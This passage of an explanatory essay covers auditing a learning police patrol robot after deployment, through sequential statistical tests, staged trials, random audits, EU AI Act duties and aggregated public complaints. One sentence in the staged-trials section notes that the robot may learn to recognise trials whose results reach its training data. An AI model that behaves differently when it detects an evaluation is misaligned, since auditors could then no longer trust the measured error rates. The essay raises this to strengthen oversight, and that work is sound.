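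Other methods let the auditor check as often as they like. In one, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and keeps betting, at fair odds, that the false-alarm rate is above 1%. If the rate is still 1%, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. The auditor can therefore update the bet after every person and give a warning if the money reaches £20. *WATCH* (Prinster et al.) develops a more general version of this method, which adapts to mild changes in the inputs and warns of harmful ones.

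A gambler who has lost almost everything during a good year takes a long time to recover when the rate rises. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero. To detect a rise from 1% to 3%, the auditor adds 1.10 to the score for each false alarm and subtracts 0.02 for each innocent person the robot passes. With a warning limit of 13.8, the average gap between needless warnings is at least a million innocent people, or about 100 days in the square. A sudden rise to 3% triggers a warning after roughly 1,100 people. This method limits how often needless warnings happen, but one will still come eventually.

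Those 1,100 people would cross the square in a few hours, but the auditor also has to know which alerts were false. If that takes three weeks, then before anyone gets a warning the robot will have wrongly flagged about 4,200 more people than it would have at the old rate. This delay is the strongest objection to relying on monitoring alone.

Hatherley and Sparrow raise another problem, which the debate about locking had largely overlooked. Copies of a learning system in different places learn from different cases, so they come to behave differently. If a city has 50 robots and one of them reaches a false-alarm rate of 3% while the others stay at 1%, the average is only 1.04%. To detect a rise to 1.5% in any individual robot, the city would have to test each one on 2,800 innocent people, or 140,000 in total. The robots could instead stay the same by sharing what they learn, a technique called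 federated learning. But a lesson that helps in one square might cause mistakes in another.

### Staged trials and random audits

The calculations assume that the auditor knows who was innocent. The robot's own records can't show this for people it passed, because of selective labels.

Staged trials can show whether a robot's detection rate has fallen, if the auditor repeats them with new actors and up-to-date criminal methods. About 250 staged offences would be enough to notice a fall from 90% to 85%. The auditor also has to keep the results out of the robot's training data, or the robot may learn to recognise the trials.

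Random audits, in which reviewers check video of people the robot did not flag, cover what actors can't imitate, but they take a lot of reviewing. Over 100 days, the robot does not flag about 985,500 people, including 500 offenders. Reviewers who checked 1% of these people would find about five offenders, which is consistent with a total of about 160 to 1,170 missed. If the robot caught 4,500 offenders, its detection rate could be anywhere from 79% to 97%.

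The auditor can get more from the same effort by concentrating on likely mistakes. Suppose 400 of the 500 missed offenders are among the 20,000 people who scored just below the alert threshold. Reviewing a random fifth of that group, or 4,000 people, would reveal about 80 offenders. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 400, with a margin of about 80 either way. The auditor still has to review some people with low scores, because the robot may have learned to give a whole class of thieves a low score. *MLDemon* (2021) instead varies the effort over time. It estimates a deployed model's current accuracy with as few expert judgements as possible by collecting more of them at key moments.

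### The EU AI Act and the police

The FDA's plans apply only to medical devices. The European Union's AI Act is broader, and its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including several used in law enforcement, such as those that assess the risk that a person will offend or profile people when detecting crime. Remote identification by face is also high-risk where the Act permits it. A patrol robot that recognised faces or scored people as likely offenders would probably count as high-risk. It is less clear whether a robot that only classifies an act in front of it as theft would too.

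Four provisions deal with systems that change:

- Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the maker did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.
- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.
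- Article 15(4) requires makers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This is the kind of feedback loop that the Oakland simulations showed.
- Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime.

The Act therefore combines advance approval with monitoring. For most law enforcement uses, however, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself, which makes the Act less demanding. Afdideh and colleagues also say that "substantial modification" is still ambiguous and that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent to the FDA's plans. Article 72 exempts police forces' sensitive operational data from monitoring, and that data may include the records that would show a rise in false alarms.

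These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

None of these provisions is specifically about retesting police detectors after they change. The AI Act requires police systems, along with many others, to be reassessed only if the change is substantial. Britain had no mandatory national test when Essex Police bought its face recognition software. A local law or a purchase contract may still require retesting, so each police force would have to check its own obligations.

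### Evidence from outside the police

Records required by law may not be suitable for measuring errors. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars in California. Their makers had to report how often the automated system disengaged during tests on public roads. People used the reports to compare companies, although the companies tested on different routes and under different conditions.

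Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that sets out what claim the data should support before anyone interprets them. For the patrol robot, it would specify what counts as a false alarm, the number of people observed, the conditions and who does the counting. If Essex Police had settled these points in advance, its four recorded false alarms in 2.6 million faces would be much easier to interpret. The contract would also have to address a conflict of interest, because the organisation with the best data is usually the one that runs the system. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude that organisation, but they ask for transparent methods and independent replication where possible.

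Reports of individual incidents can also miss gradual deterioration. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and others of 943 reports about AI medical devices in an FDA database. Such deterioration did not appear there because it doesn't count as an adverse event. A rise in the robot's false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% could also go unnoticed if police investigated each complaint separately.

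*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports from the public and looking for patterns across them. Its model is the American database of vaccine side effects. Doctors had noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the database helped show that the added risk was mainly in younger men. Similarly, 40 complaints from couriers could reveal a fault in the robot that no single complaint would. Dai and colleagues note that an outside body running such a system could pressure the operator, but would know little beyond what people reported.

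A city can't calculate an error rate directly from the number of complaints, because many people who are wrongly stopped may never complain. Some may not even know that a robot raised the alert. A city could require officers to tell everyone stopped because of an alert that this was the reason, and to give them the time of the alert and the software version.
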